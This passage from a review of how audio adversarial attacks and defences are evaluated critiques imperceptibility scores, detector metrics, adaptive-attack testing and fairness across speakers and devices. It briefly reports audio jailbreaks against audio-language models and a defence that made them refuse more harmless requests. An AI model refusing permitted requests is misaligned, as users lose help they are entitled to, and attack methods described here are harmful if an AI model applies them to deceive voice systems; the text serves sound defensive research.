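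Quality scores are also much easier to use on large collections. Jin and colleagues ran NISQA on 2,000 clips, but their listeners heard only five from each method. Huang and Toda made a sensible compromise by running their listening test only on the set of clips whose quality was in doubt, because PESQ and their own listening had already revealed severe damage in another set.

Researchers also reuse measures from the papers they compare against. Jin and colleagues chose NISQA partly because two earlier papers had used it. Sun and colleagues, three of whom also worked on Jin's study, used NISQA again and tested two of the same rival attacks. Those attacks had average scores of 1.33 and 1.54 in Jin's study but 0.85 and 1.14 in Sun's, possibly because the test recordings differed. The new attacks therefore cannot be compared directly using NISQA scores from the two papers.

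Sun and colleagues label the NISQA result "MOS" (mean opinion score), though no listeners took part. They describe the scale as running from 1 to 5, so the score of 0.85 could not be an average of listeners' ratings.

Researchers can keep using a measure out of habit despite known doubts about it. *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition* (2022) used signal-to-noise ratio and PESQ to measure imperceptibility while acknowledging that nobody knew how closely they matched human hearing. A year later, Duan and colleagues found that signal-to-noise ratio correlated only weakly with listeners' ratings, yet three of the seven papers in the table still report it. *SoundBreak* uses scale-invariant signal-to-noise ratio alongside LPIPS, a similarity score developed for images.

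Comparing an attack with weak rivals can make a poor result look good. Sun and colleagues report the best imperceptibility among attacks that can disrupt speech recognition, but their signal-to-noise ratio is −6.96 dB, which means the perturbation has about five times the power of the speech. It is quieter than the two rival perturbations, with ratios of −10.22 and −21.83 dB, but its ratio is no evidence that people would miss it.

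### Why a method tends to win on its own measure

Suppose that many different perturbations would make an attack succeed on a given recording. Method A chooses the one with the lowest value of some measure *m*, such as total energy. Method B chooses the one with the lowest value of another measure *q*, such as the excess over a masking threshold. If both searches work perfectly, then

*m*(A) ≤ *m*(B) and *q*(B) ≤ *q*(A)

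Each method scores at least as well as the other on the measure it optimises. This would be true even if neither measure were related to hearing, so the better score is not evidence that people notice the perturbation less. In practice, a search may not find the best perturbation, but the advantage usually remains.

Speech enhancement has the same problem. *Perceptual Quality Loss or Loss of Perceptual Quality?* (2026) points out that training a program to improve one score may worsen others. In *The PESQetarian* (2024), researchers deliberately encouraged distortion during training and still achieved good PESQ scores.

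In Makarov and colleagues' study, different measures gave different rankings for settings of the same attack. The researchers fixed the L2 limit and varied how far the perturbation could exceed the masking threshold. With an allowance of 20 dB, the signal-to-noise ratio was 12.9 dB and the POLQA score was 3.19. The masking model predicts that removing the allowance makes the perturbation harder to hear, but the ratio fell to 7.9 dB and the POLQA score to 2.55. Without listening tests, we can't tell whether the masking model or POLQA gave the correct ranking.

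Sun and colleagues also used a masking model and say it hides their perturbation. Removing the model changed the signal-to-noise ratio from −6.96 to −7.04 dB and the NISQA score from 1.632 to 1.625. These differences are negligible, but neither measure tests masking directly. Measuring how far the perturbation exceeded the masking threshold would have shown whether the method worked as intended, and a listening test would have shown whether people noticed a difference.

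Liu, Wu and colleagues compared their adversarial perturbations with random noise under the same limits. At the strictest limit, random noise had the better PESQ score (2.66 against 2.37), but the adversarial perturbations did better on one measure of speaker similarity (0.67 against 0.51). That measure comes from the same family of translation models that the researchers were attacking. They conclude that the adversarial perturbations sound better than random ones, particularly in preserving the voice, but PESQ alone would have supported the opposite conclusion at this limit.

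### An example in which the ranking reverses

Two reasonable measures can disagree. For example, the invented one-second clip from the discussion of size measures has 0.4 seconds of speech with a root-mean-square value of 0.1 and 0.6 seconds of background at 0.005. Its average power is 0.004015.

Attack A adds a steady hiss with a magnitude of 0.004 throughout the clip. The hiss has a power of 0.004², or 0.000016, so the signal-to-noise ratio is 10 log₁₀(0.004015/0.000016), or 24 dB.

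Attack B adds a perturbation only during the spoken words. Its root-mean-square value there is 0.02, and it is concentrated at frequencies where the voice should mask it. Averaged over the clip, its power is 0.4 × 0.02², or 0.00016, ten times that of A. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore only 14 dB.

Suppose 20 people each complete ten ABX trials for each attack. They answer correctly in 160 of 200 trials for attack A and 110 of 200 for attack B.

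| Measure | Attack A | Attack B | Better for the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio, whole clip | 24 dB | 14 dB | A |
| Signal-to-noise ratio, speech only | 28 dB | 14 dB | A |
| Signal-to-noise ratio, background only | 2 dB | No perturbation | B |
| Correct ABX answers | 80% | 55% | B |

Listeners heard A in about 60% of trials and B in about 10%, after correction for guessing. The hiss of A is almost as loud as the background between words, while the speech covers most of B. Even with correct figures, a paper that reported only the overall signal-to-noise ratio would rank A first, and one that reported only the ABX result would rank B first.

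The ABX result better indicates whether people can tell the altered clip from the original, although B would still narrowly fail an equivalence test with a margin of 60%.

The ABX result does not show which attack is more useful. To find out, a researcher could adjust the strength of both attacks until listeners scored the same in an ABX test, then compare their success rates. Comparing them at the same signal-to-noise ratio would instead show which attack succeeds more often with a given amount of energy.

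### Which differences are justified

Studies should not all be required to use the same test, because different claims need different evidence. *On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples* argues that online studies are poorly suited to testing imperceptibility, because researchers cannot control participants' equipment or hearing. It uses an online study to test the weaker claim that the audio is plausible. Using several measures also makes it harder for a method to look good by exploiting the flaws of a single measure.

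Two studies can report different measures even when they make the same claim about the same kind of sound. Sun and colleagues, like Makarov and colleagues, tried to hide a perturbation beneath speech. Makarov and colleagues had a good reason to use POLQA, which compares audio with the original, because their originals already contained noise. Sun and colleagues used NISQA, which ignores the original, although they had the original recordings and nothing about their attack required that choice.

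The number of listeners also has little to do with how strong a study's claims are. Jin and colleagues used 49 listeners to show that their method sounded better than three others, by more than a point on a five-point scale. Liu, Wu and colleagues used 20 to support a claim of imperceptibility, which would normally require more.

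## How defences are scored

Defences do different jobs, so researchers score them in different ways. Lan and colleagues' 2022 survey sorts defences for speaker recognition into those that retrain the model, those that detect adversarial audio and those that purify it. These groups also fit speech recognition. A fourth group is hardware that disrupts an attack before it becomes a digital recording.

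| Family | What the defence does | Usual scores |
|---|---|---|
| Detectors and liveness checks | Flag suspicious audio, or audio that does not come from a live person | Detection rate, false alarm rate, equal error rate, area under the curve |
| Input cleaning | Compresses, filters or rebuilds audio before recognition | Word error rate on attacked and clean speech |
| Robust training | Trains the model on adversarial audio | Accuracy within a perturbation limit |
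| Hardware | Blocks or disrupts the signal at the microphone | Share of injected commands blocked, working distance, cost |

### Scores for detectors

A detector gives each recording a suspicion score and flags it if the score passes a threshold. Two rates describe how well this works:

detection rate = attacks flagged / all attacks

false alarm rate = harmless recordings flagged / all harmless recordings

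Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless recordings. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate for every threshold. The area under this curve is the probability that a randomly chosen attack looks more suspicious to the detector than a randomly chosen harmless recording, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the share of attacks missed equals the share of harmless recordings flagged.

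The area under the curve and the equal error rate can both hide large differences between detectors. Suppose detector A ranks 90% of attacks above every harmless recording and the other 10% below them all. Detector B ranks every attack above 90% of harmless recordings but below the remaining 10%, perhaps because the speakers in those recordings have unusual voices. Both detectors have an area under the curve of 0.9 and an equal error rate of 10%. But A can catch 90% of attacks with no false alarms, while B can't catch any without also flagging 10% of harmless recordings.

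The names of the scores also cause confusion. Lan and colleagues define detection accuracy as the share of adversarial examples that a detector judges correctly, so a detector that flagged everything would score 100%. FAR stands for the false alarm rate in Erbacher's *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), but in *SpeechGuard* (2026) it stands for the false acceptance rate, the share of attacks that get through.

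An equal error rate can also describe the speaker verification system that a defence protects, rather than a detector. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) reports that an attack raised such a system's equal error rate to 69%. This is worse than guessing, because the attack made impostors match the claimed user better than the real user did. The paper uses equal error rate to score its method for cleaning recordings. It also uses the method as a detector, flagging any recording whose speaker score changes a lot after cleaning, and reports a detection rate for that use.

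### Scores for input cleaning and robust training

Cleaning needs at least two tests, because software that removes a perturbation may also damage speech. The damage is

cleaning cost = word error rate on cleaned harmless speech − word error rate on the same speech without cleaning

In *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026) passed attacked speech through several codecs. They used 1,000 recordings and two speech recognisers, Whisper and wav2vec 2.0. The attack was untargeted and was not adapted to the codecs.

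| Input | Word error rate, Whisper | Word error rate, wav2vec 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean speech, no codec | 5.3% | 3.9% |
| Attacked speech, no codec | 38.5% | 10.1% |
| Attacked speech after MP3 | 19.6% | 17.5% |
| Attacked speech after Opus | 19.2% | 16.7% |
| Attacked speech after Mimi, a neural codec | 8.9% | 5.2% |

Mimi removed about 89% of the errors that the attack had added for Whisper and 80% for wav2vec 2.0. MP3 roughly halved Whisper's error rate but made wav2vec 2.0's higher than it was with no defence. The two recognisers had similar error rates after MP3, although the attack had affected them very differently, so much of the remaining error probably came from the heavy compression. A study could check this by compressing clean speech in the same way.

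Robust training is usually scored by accuracy within a perturbation limit. A recording counts as correct only if the model's output stays correct for every perturbation tested up to that limit. Researchers can't test every possible perturbation, so the result is an upper bound, and a better attack may lower it.

A score is also hard to interpret without the perturbation limit. In the same study, the attack raised Whisper's word error rate from 5.3% to 6.8% at an L-infinity limit of 0.0001, to 77% at 0.005 and to 96% at 0.02. Whisper had not been trained to resist the attack, but a robustly trained model could also score well at one limit and badly at another. Prescott and colleagues note that such training typically helps only against perturbations like those used in training.

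Robust training can also reduce accuracy on ordinary speech, as Abdullah and colleagues warned in 2020. They doubted that it would stop attacks that exploit feature extraction, because the model can receive nearly the same features from an attack as from a harmless recording.

When the protected model is a detector, researchers score robust training with detector measures. *Adversarial Attacks on Audio Deepfake Detection* (2025) retrained four programs that recognise synthetic speech. Under attack, the average equal error rate was 28% for programs that analyse the waveform and 18% for those that analyse its frequencies. All these results were still worse than those without an attack.

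### Scores for hardware

Studies of hardware defences usually count blocked commands. *MetaGuardian* describes a 3D-printed attachment that fits over a device's microphone. The attachment filters out ultrasound and strongly amplifies frequencies between 2,000 and 4,000 Hz, which distorts adversarial perturbations. The paper's main score, the protection success rate, is the percentage of attempts that fail, out of 30 for each attack. The attachment scored 100% at the distances where earlier studies reported the attacks working, and above 93% for ultrasonic commands from half a metre.

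This score gives the defence credit for attacks that would have failed anyway. If an attack succeeds in a share *a* of attempts without the defence, and the defence stops a share *b* of those successes, then

protection success rate = 1 − *a*(1 − *b*)

One of the ultrasonic attacks had a reported success rate of 50% at its maximum distance of 7.62 metres. An attachment that blocked nothing (*b* = 0) would therefore score 50%. A score of 100% is still good evidence of protection, but only about 15 of the 30 attempts would have tested the attachment, because the rest would have failed anyway. A defence that blocked all 15 could still let through up to 18% of otherwise successful attacks, at the 95% confidence level. Running the same attempts without the attachment would show how many succeed when nothing blocks them.

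### Why the scores do not convert into one another

Suppose 100 users each say "turn off the kitchen light", and an attacker alters every recording so that the assistant transcribes it as "unlock the front door". Without a defence, the attacker's phrase appears in all 100 transcripts. After a defence cleans the recordings, the phrase appears in five, so the attack success rate falls from 100% to 5%.

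The other 95 transcripts are still poor. A typical one reads "turn of the chicken light", with two of the five words wrong. The five hijacked transcripts contain 20 word errors and the other 95 contain 180, so the word error rate is 40% (200 errors in 500 spoken words).

*A Study of the Security on Voice Processing Systems* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes attacks that take control of a device from those that stop it working for its owner. Cleaning the audio works fairly well against the first kind but fails against the second, because most users still can't turn off the light.

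A defence can also have a low word error rate and still let attacks through. If a different cleaner left the same five recordings hijacked but restored the other 95 perfectly, the word error rate would be only 4%. This is lower than Whisper's error rate on clean speech in Prescott and colleagues' study, yet one attempt in 20 would still unlock the door. An attacker who could make 20 independent attempts would have a 64% chance of getting in.

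Researchers can calculate an attack success rate from a detection rate only if they measure detection on attacks that would otherwise succeed. *From Pixels to Trajectory* (2025) did this for an attack that changes the rhythm and pitch of speech. The attack fooled a recogniser with 87.6% of 500 recordings, and the detector caught 95.74% of those successes when set to a false alarm rate of 1%. The share of attacks that fooled the recogniser and escaped detection was therefore 0.876 × (1 − 0.9574), or about 3.7%.

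Even this figure is not directly comparable with 3.7% for a cleaner. A detector that catches an attack usually rejects the recording, so the user has to repeat the request, while a successful cleaner recovers the user's words. *SpeechGuard* uses both approaches against backdoors, which attackers plant by corrupting a model's training data. It reports missed attacks for its detector and the fall in attack success for its cleaner. A combined result would require running the whole system on the same recordings and counting the attacks that succeed and the ordinary commands that still work. ASVspoof 5, a benchmark for detecting fake speech, scores a detector and a voice check together in this way.

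A defence may also make assistants built on language models refuse harmless requests. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* reports that one defence cut the success rate of the strongest attack from 46% to 10% but substantially increased these refusals. Neither the attack success rate nor a word error rate would have shown that increase.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

Most commands an assistant hears are harmless, so even a low false alarm rate can produce many false alarms. If one command in 10,000 is an attack, a million commands would contain 100 attacks and 999,900 harmless commands. A detector with a 99% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate would correctly flag 99 attacks and wrongly flag 9,999 harmless commands, so only about one alarm in 100 would be real.

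In general, if *p* is the share of commands that are attacks, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are real = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

This share is called precision. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, used the same numbers for a medical test and applied the reasoning to computer security. He imagined a small network that recorded a million events a day, 20 of them from intrusions. A detector that caught every intrusion would still need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. In 2022, Erbacher found only slight progress, with most false alarm rates still around 1 in 100 and a few at 1 in 1,000.

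The problem does not show up in a balanced test set. With 1,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless recordings, the detector in the example would raise 990 real alarms and 10 false ones, for a precision of 99%. Its detection and false alarm rates are the same as before, and precision is higher only because attacks are 5,000 times more common.

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, does not solve this problem. It is 99% in both the balanced test and everyday use, while a detector that never raised an alarm would be 99.99% accurate in everyday use. *Your Microphone Array Retains Your Identity* (2025; first presented at a conference in 2022) reports 99.84% accuracy for its liveness check on 32,780 recordings. That means about 52 errors, but the accuracy does not show how many were false alarms. If half the recordings were harmless and all 52 errors were false alarms, the false alarm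 rate would be 0.32%. With one attack per 10,000 commands, only about 3% of alarms would then be real.

*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends reporting precision alongside the detection rate, and considering ROC curves only up to a false alarm rate that people could tolerate. It reviewed 30 security papers and found that more than half used performance measures that were at least partly unsuitable. Precision, however, is meaningful only if the test contains a realistic share of attacks. Publishing the detection and false alarm rates at a fixed threshold is more useful, because readers can then calculate precision for any share of attacks they think plausible.

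In *From Pixels to Trajectory*, loosening the detection threshold to permit a false alarm rate of 5% instead of 1% raised the detection rate by only about one percentage point, from 95.74% to 96.76%. If one in every 10,000 commands were an attack, this change would reduce the share of alarms that are real from about 1 in 100 to about 1 in 500.

How much false alarms matter depends on what the assistant does after one. In a household that gives 20 commands a day, a 1% false alarm rate means one false alarm every five days on average. That may be acceptable if the assistant just asks the user to repeat the command. It would be much less acceptable if the assistant locked the account or sent a security warning, which people would probably learn to ignore.

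Researchers need a lot of harmless speech to show that a false alarm rate is very low. In the example, about half of all alarms would be real if the false alarm rate were 1 in 10,000. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than that, researchers would need about 30,000 independent harmless recordings with no false alarms.

### What defence papers leave out

In their 2020 survey, Abdullah and colleagues compared five defences and put a question mark wherever the original papers gave no information. Three defences had a question mark for whether they could withstand an adaptive attacker, and two had one for working distance. All five had question marks for whether they forced attackers to spend more resources or distort their audio more.

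The survey lists two distances for loudspeaker attacks, which show why this information matters. One defence worked at 6 centimetres and another at 5 metres, while the survey estimated that an attacker's loudspeaker could be about 6 metres away in an average American room. The survey's table also has no columns for false alarms, delay or the effect on ordinary speech, so a designer could not have used it to find out whether any of the five defences would annoy users.

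The 2025 papers on two hardware defences and the 2026 codec study report more results, but still leave some out. *SUAD* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents a defence against ultrasonic commands in which a phone's own loudspeaker continuously plays an ultrasonic signal. This signal mixes with an incoming ultrasonic command in the microphone and garbles it. When there is no attack, the signal should have little effect on ordinary speech. The defence blocked more than 98% of attempts for each of three attacks from 50 centimetres away.

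This result does not support Liu, Zhu and colleagues' conclusion that the defence has a minimal false positive rate, because every attempt in the calculation was an attack, and false positives concern harmless commands. In a separate, more relevant test, they played ordinary activation commands 100 times with the defence running and report no interference. Even if all 100 worked, the true failure rate could be as high as 3% at the 95% confidence level.

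*MetaGuardian* reports that devices recognised 100% of ordinary commands in tests with synthetic speech and recordings of 20 volunteers. It adds that filtering ultrasound may interfere with other functions, such as detecting gestures or nearby objects, which a test of spoken commands alone would miss. As a control, Prescott and colleagues passed speech with random noise through their codecs. The error rate stayed close to that for clean speech after the same codec, which helps to separate the effects of the attack from those of the codec.

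Delay matters for detectors and cleaners because they process each command before the assistant can act on it. Lan and colleagues listed delay as a criterion in 2022 and noted that two retraining studies had left it out. That omission is less serious because retraining usually adds no extra step when the model is in use. The *MetaGuardian* attachment has no electronics, so it should add almost no delay. Power use is a bigger concern than delay for SUAD because the phone has to emit sound continuously. Liu, Zhu and colleagues describe this as low-power but give no measurements of power use or delay.

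Some young people may be able to hear SUAD's 18 kHz signal, and a constant tone could be more annoying than an occasional false alarm. Defences that emit sound therefore also need listening tests, ideally with teenagers.

The most serious gap in the two hardware studies concerns what the attacker knows about the defence. Liu, Zhu and colleagues varied the frequency and timing of attacks but did not test an adaptive attacker. *MetaGuardian* acknowledges that its defence blocks fixed frequency bands and would be ineffective against attacks that switch frequency. Prescott and colleagues did test adaptive attackers, which changed their conclusions about which codec settings worked best.

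### What a "defensible or not" table can tell a designer

Designers have to choose between defences whose scores are not comparable. To help them, Xu and colleagues published a table in 2024 that rates six types of defence against several kinds of attack. Each entry is "defensible", "probably defensible" or "indefensible".

Readers can use the table to find gaps in coverage. For example, it rates all three forms of audio conversion (encoding, filtering and reducing the sampling rate) as defensible against adversarial attacks. It rates the same methods as indefensible against attacks that inject signals through the microphone's hardware, and against malicious voice apps with names that sound like those of real services. Audio conversion is therefore not enough for a designer who is worried about all of these attacks.

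The "defensible" ratings are harder to use because they don't show how many attacks a defence stops, how much it burdens users or what the attacker knows. Xu and colleagues give a single rating to liveness checks based on features of the human voice, although 15 papers propose them. They also describe limits in their text that the ratings don't reflect. An attacker who knows which conversion a system uses may be able to adapt to it. A person speaking through a specially designed tube can get past a liveness check because the voice is human. Asking users to respond to a challenge covers the widest range of attacks in the table, but adds a step.

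Prescott and colleagues' results show that a single rating can be misleading. The table rates MP3 encoding as defensible, yet it increased wav2vec 2.0's errors even though the attack was not designed to get around it. MP3 might still stop a targeted attack, which their study did not test. More errors in exchange for that protection might be acceptable in a voice-controlled lock, but probably not in dictation software.

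## How the choice of attacks, recordings and devices favours a defence

Researchers who propose a defence usually also choose the attacks, recordings and devices for testing it. They may have practical reasons for these choices, such as computing costs or the availability of software, but an easy test can raise the defence's score as much as improving the defence would.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks

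In a fixed attack, the attacker designs a sound to fool an undefended system, and researchers then check whether it still works with the defence in place. Suppose a defence removes all frequencies above 4,000 Hz. If most of the perturbation happens to lie above 4,000 Hz, the defence will score well. But an attacker who knows about the filter can keep the perturbation below 4,000 Hz, where the filter won't remove it.

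*Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition* (2022) introduced a test platform called SpeakerGuard and tested 22 ways of changing a recording or its features before recognition. One was a new method, feature compression, which merges similar frames of features. The speaker recognition system had to identify which of ten people was speaking, and it was right for 99.8% of untouched recordings.

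Some defences did well against fixed attacks. PGD, a standard attack that adjusts the waveform step by step, reduced the undefended system's accuracy to 0%. Adding random noise raised it to 81%, and rounding the sample values raised it to 67%. On untouched recordings, the noise lowered accuracy by 11 percentage points and the rounding by 13. The researchers then repeated the tests with attackers who knew about each defence. The table compares these results with those for fixed attacks.

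| Defence | Adaptive attacker who sees only the system's output | Adaptive attacker with full access to the system |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, filtering or a lower sampling rate | Mostly weaker | Weaker |
| Rounding sample values | Weaker | Weaker |
| MP3 or AAC with a variable bit rate | Stronger | Weaker |
| Compression with a constant bit rate | Weaker | Little changed, unless the perturbation was much larger |
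| Random noise | Little changed, with one exception | Weaker |
| Feature compression | Little changed | Weaker |

Random noise and feature compression give a slightly different result each time. An attacker who sees only the output therefore can't easily tell whether a change to the sound helped, but one with full access can average out the randomness.

The most resistant system combined feature compression with adversarial training. On a second model, which distinguished 251 speakers, this combination kept 85.5% accuracy against adaptive PGD, compared with 53.8% for adversarial training alone. When the researchers tuned the attack, using 1,000 of the recordings, accuracy fell to 60.6% for the combination and 47.0% for adversarial training alone, so more than half of the combination's apparent advantage disappeared. The remaining advantage is useful, and the tuned attack needed 27,500 runs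 of the model instead of 100. A different attack, with no limit on how much it could change the audio, succeeded almost every time, but its PESQ score of 1.4 suggests that people would have noticed the damage.

Adding a second defence did not always help. When the researchers added median smoothing or a lower sampling rate to adversarial training, accuracy against adaptive PGD fell from 53.8% to about 44%.

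The choice of task can also make a defence look better than it is. A system that identifies a speaker from a group of ten always picks one of them, whereas a voice check must also reject strangers. *QFA2SR* (2023) describes a later test of seven of the 22 defences on systems that can reject strangers. The defences worked by pushing the scores of altered voices below the acceptance threshold, but they also lowered the scores of normal voices. A test without a threshold would not show how many genuine users are rejected as a result.

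### When an adaptive test is too weak

An attacker who knows about a defence can still use a fixed attack, so the best adaptive attack is at least as strong as any fixed one with the same perturbation limit. If a defence scores better against an adaptive attack than against a fixed one, as variable-rate compression did, the adaptive attack was probably badly suited to the defence. The SpeakerGuard study similarly attributes the apparent strength of constant-rate compression to the attack's rough approximation of what compression does to sound. A better approximation might defeat the defence.

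Prescott and colleagues examined this problem in neural codecs in 2026. A neural codec describes each moment of sound with a series of codes, each of which corrects part of the error left by the previous ones, so using more codes gives a more faithful copy of the speech. Against a fixed attack, an intermediate number of codes often worked best, because using fewer lost some of the speech and using more preserved more of the perturbation.

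The standard adaptive attack produced suspiciously low error rates, which seemed to confirm that the codecs worked. At an L-infinity limit of 0.005, Whisper's word error rate was only about 7% with each of three neural codecs. With the same codec settings, the fixed attack had caused error rates of 9% to 11%, even though the attacker knew less and the limit was only 0.001.

Prescott and colleagues found that the adaptive attack made modest progress towards its goal. They then designed another attack around the way neural codecs choose their codes. It made much more progress and caused substantially more errors at the coarse and middle settings, so the middle settings largely lost their advantage. Even this test may favour the codecs, because the researchers did not tune the attack for each one. They also tested only the basic versions of the two recognisers, on clear recordings of read English.

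### A different kind of attack

A defence can also fail against an attacker who knows nothing about it but uses a method its designers did not expect. Most attacks add a perturbation directly to the waveform. The attack in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, from June 2026, instead changes a neural network's description of the speech and generates a new waveform from the result.

The researchers tested eight defences on a version of Whisper. Four were forms of adversarial training, and the other four processed the input before recognition. They designed all the attacks on an undefended model, so none took the defences into account. The table gives word error rates for English. VMI-FGSM is a waveform attack intended to transfer well between models. AudioPure is a defence that rebuilds the sound with a generative model.

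| Defence | No attack | PGD | VMI-FGSM | Changed speech features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 61% | 79% | 75% |
| Adversarial training (four forms) | 6% | 8–10% | 30–39% | 67–71% |
| Low-pass filter | 6% | 16% | 42% | 68% |
| WaveGuard | 7% | 15% | 55% | 57% |
| AudioPure | 6% | 8% | 42% | 71% |
| PVP Vote | 5% | 46% | 78% | 79% |

A study that used only PGD could have reported that adversarial training almost solved the problem. Results from VMI-FGSM would have cast doubt on that conclusion, and results from the new attack, which changes speech features, contradict it. But VMI-FGSM already did about as much damage to WaveGuard and PVP Vote as the new attack did. Therefore, only some of the defences had a weakness that waveform tests missed and the new attack exposed.

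Such different attacks are hard to compare fairly because no single size limit applies to all of them. The researchers rejected any attack setting that scored below 2.5 on DNSMOS, NISQA or UTMOS, and used the strongest setting left. These scores can miss changes that people hear, so some attacks may have been more noticeable than others. In a listening test of the new attack, ten volunteers judged 86% of the pairs of original and altered clips indistinguishable. The paper does not give a comparable figure for identical pairs or for the other attacks.

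Earlier results also depended on the kind of attack. In their 2023 survey, Wang and colleagues tested four of WaveGuard's signal-processing methods on SMACK, an attack that changes the rhythm and pitch of speech. The best method stopped only three of ten SMACK clips, though it stopped all ten from an attack that adds a short perturbation. The count of three may be too high, because the researchers counted a clip as stopped if its transcript changed at all, even if the new transcript was wrong.

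In the SpeakerGuard study, adversarial training raised accuracy against PGD from 0% to more than 50%, but accuracy against an attack based on signal processing was 0.03% with or without the training.

Attacks can also differ in strength even when their perturbations are the same size. In the same study, variable-rate AAC compression gave 87.5% accuracy against SirenAttack and 0% against PGD, although both attacks had a signal-to-noise ratio of about 31 dB. SirenAttack stops searching soon after it finds a sound that works, so a small further change can stop that sound from working. PGD keeps searching and finds sounds that are harder to disrupt.

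Averaging over many attacks doesn't remove this problem, because the average depends on the mix of attacks. The researchers used 22 attack settings based on seven methods, and 12 of the settings came from PGD and a closely related method. Average accuracy over all 22 settings was 39% with AMR, a codec for mobile phone calls, and 40% with median smoothing. If the seven methods are weighted equally, the figures become 53% and 50%, so AMR scores higher. Neither average is correct for every purpose, so designers need the results for each attack.

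### Recordings played in real rooms

An attacker might use synthetic speech to imitate a device's owner. In 2025, Müller and colleagues examined how playback in real rooms affects detectors of such speech. They played genuine and synthetic speech in six languages through the 109 combinations of loudspeaker and microphone described earlier.

All six publicly available detectors did worse on the replayed sound. The best detector's equal error rate rose from 10.6% to 24.8%. The researchers then retrained that detector on each of five datasets. The best retrained version had an equal error rate of 4.7% on the original files and 18.2% on the replayed ones.

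Almost all the additional errors were missed fakes. The retrained detector still recognised about 98% of genuine recordings after replay, but its accuracy on synthetic speech from four generators fell from 82–100% to 41–66%. Adding artificial noise to the original files changed these figures by at most about three percentage points, so a researcher who added noise instead of replaying the recordings in a real room would have missed the problem.

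Training the detector with the acoustics of the rooms and equipment reduced the equal error rate on replayed speech to 11%. The error rate would probably be higher elsewhere, because the acoustics came from the same set-ups as the test recordings. In *EchoFake*, Zhang, Huang and Ren (2025) also found that detectors trained on existing datasets did poorly on replayed audio, with an average accuracy of 59.6%. Training on their own replayed recordings helped, but *ReplayFactor* (2026) reports that unfamiliar speech generators and playback devices remain difficult even for detectors trained on replayed audio.

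These results concern synthetic voices, and replay may affect adversarial perturbations differently. Müller and colleagues point out that a perturbation can lose its effect between the loudspeaker and the microphone. An attacker may compensate by making it stronger. For one attack on speaker verification, Wang and colleagues used a signal-to-noise ratio of about 20 dB for files and about 0 dB over the air. WaveGuard's rounding method stopped five of ten clips as files but only one of ten over the air. At 0 dB, the perturbation is as powerful as the speech and would be easy for people to hear, so the defence was weakest where a listener was most likely to intervene.

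The language of the recordings may matter too. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, AudioPure raised the error rate for untouched English by less than two percentage points, but raised the character error rate for untouched Mandarin from 6% to 28%. The 28% figure needs checking, because the error rate with AudioPure was only 6% for Mandarin recordings altered by one of the attacks.

### Differences between speakers

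An average score can hide the fact that a defence protects some people better than others, or rejects their ordinary commands more often. Richards, Raff and Matuszek (2023), in *Measuring Equality in Machine Learning Security Defenses*, tested this with programs that recognise single spoken words. For each characteristic, such as accent, they measured

gap = highest rate for any group − lowest rate for any group

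When the same 60 people supplied both the training and the test recordings, adversarial training tended to narrow the gaps in protection between accents and between age groups. In a larger dataset, where the test speakers were not necessarily in the training data, it tended to widen the gaps for accent, age and gender. These are correlations across 25 trained models in the first dataset and 34 in the second, so they can't be used to predict the result for any particular model.

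Richards and colleagues also compared two methods that reject suspicious commands. Neural rejection rejects a command whose internal features are unlike those of the training data. Randomised smoothing runs the recogniser on many noisy copies of a command and rejects it if the answers disagree too much.

With neural rejection, the false alarm rate in the larger dataset was about 34%, averaged over a wide range of thresholds. The rate differed by about 27 percentage points between accents, 10 between age groups and 1 between genders. With randomised smoothing, the difference between accents ranged from 18 to 0.3 points, and increasing the number of noisy copies made it smaller.

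Richards and colleagues conclude that randomised smoothing is fairer, but their evidence is incomplete. Smoothing's overall false alarm rate fell as low as 0.1%, and a method that rejects almost nobody must have a small gap in false alarms between groups. The researchers did not measure how many attacks either method caught.

Collecting more recordings from neglected groups may not be enough. With neural rejection, an accent's share of the training data had almost no correlation with its false alarm rate (−0.04).

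The evidence that training data matter is stronger for detectors of synthetic speech. *DeepFense* (2026) reports each detector's equal error rate separately for women and men. All five detectors trained on one dataset did worse on women's voices, while all five trained on another did worse on men's. Women supplied about 81% of the recordings in the second dataset, and the paper attributes the difference to this imbalance. The reversal is good evidence that the detectors' design was not the main cause, but weaker evidence that the imbalance was, because the datasets probably differed in other ways.

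*Towards Trustworthy Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites earlier work that also found differences by accent and language. Most studies would not reveal such differences. According to *Gender Fairness in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026), researchers rarely report how errors are distributed between groups, and an overall equal error rate cannot show that distribution.

### Differences between microphones

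A software detector that works on one phone may fail on another because their microphones respond differently. *MetaGuardian* tested this in 2025 with LipRead, an older method that looks for traces of ultrasonic commands in recorded sound. The command "turn on hotspot" was recorded 30 times on several devices, and the three features that LipRead uses differed between devices: average power by 17%, the signal's correlation with itself by 22%, and the asymmetry of its amplitude by 81%. As a result, LipRead accepted the attack as a legitimate command on an iPhone 14 Pro, a Xiaomi 14 and a Pixel 8 Pro.

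These researchers were promoting a rival defence, so they had an interest in showing that software detectors are unreliable. They tested only one command and did not report detection and false alarm rates for each phone. A manufacturer could also tune the detector to its own microphones, which might remove much of the problem. Still, the experiment shows that a threshold set on one device may not work on another.

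Wang and colleagues independently tested another detector, Void, which is designed to distinguish live speech from sound played through loudspeakers. They recorded the test sounds with an iPhone 13 Pro. Void blocked every clip from three kinds of adversarial attack but also rejected 23% of live human speech. The phone's microphone may have contributed to these false alarms, but the researchers did not compare it with other microphones.

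### Commercial systems that change

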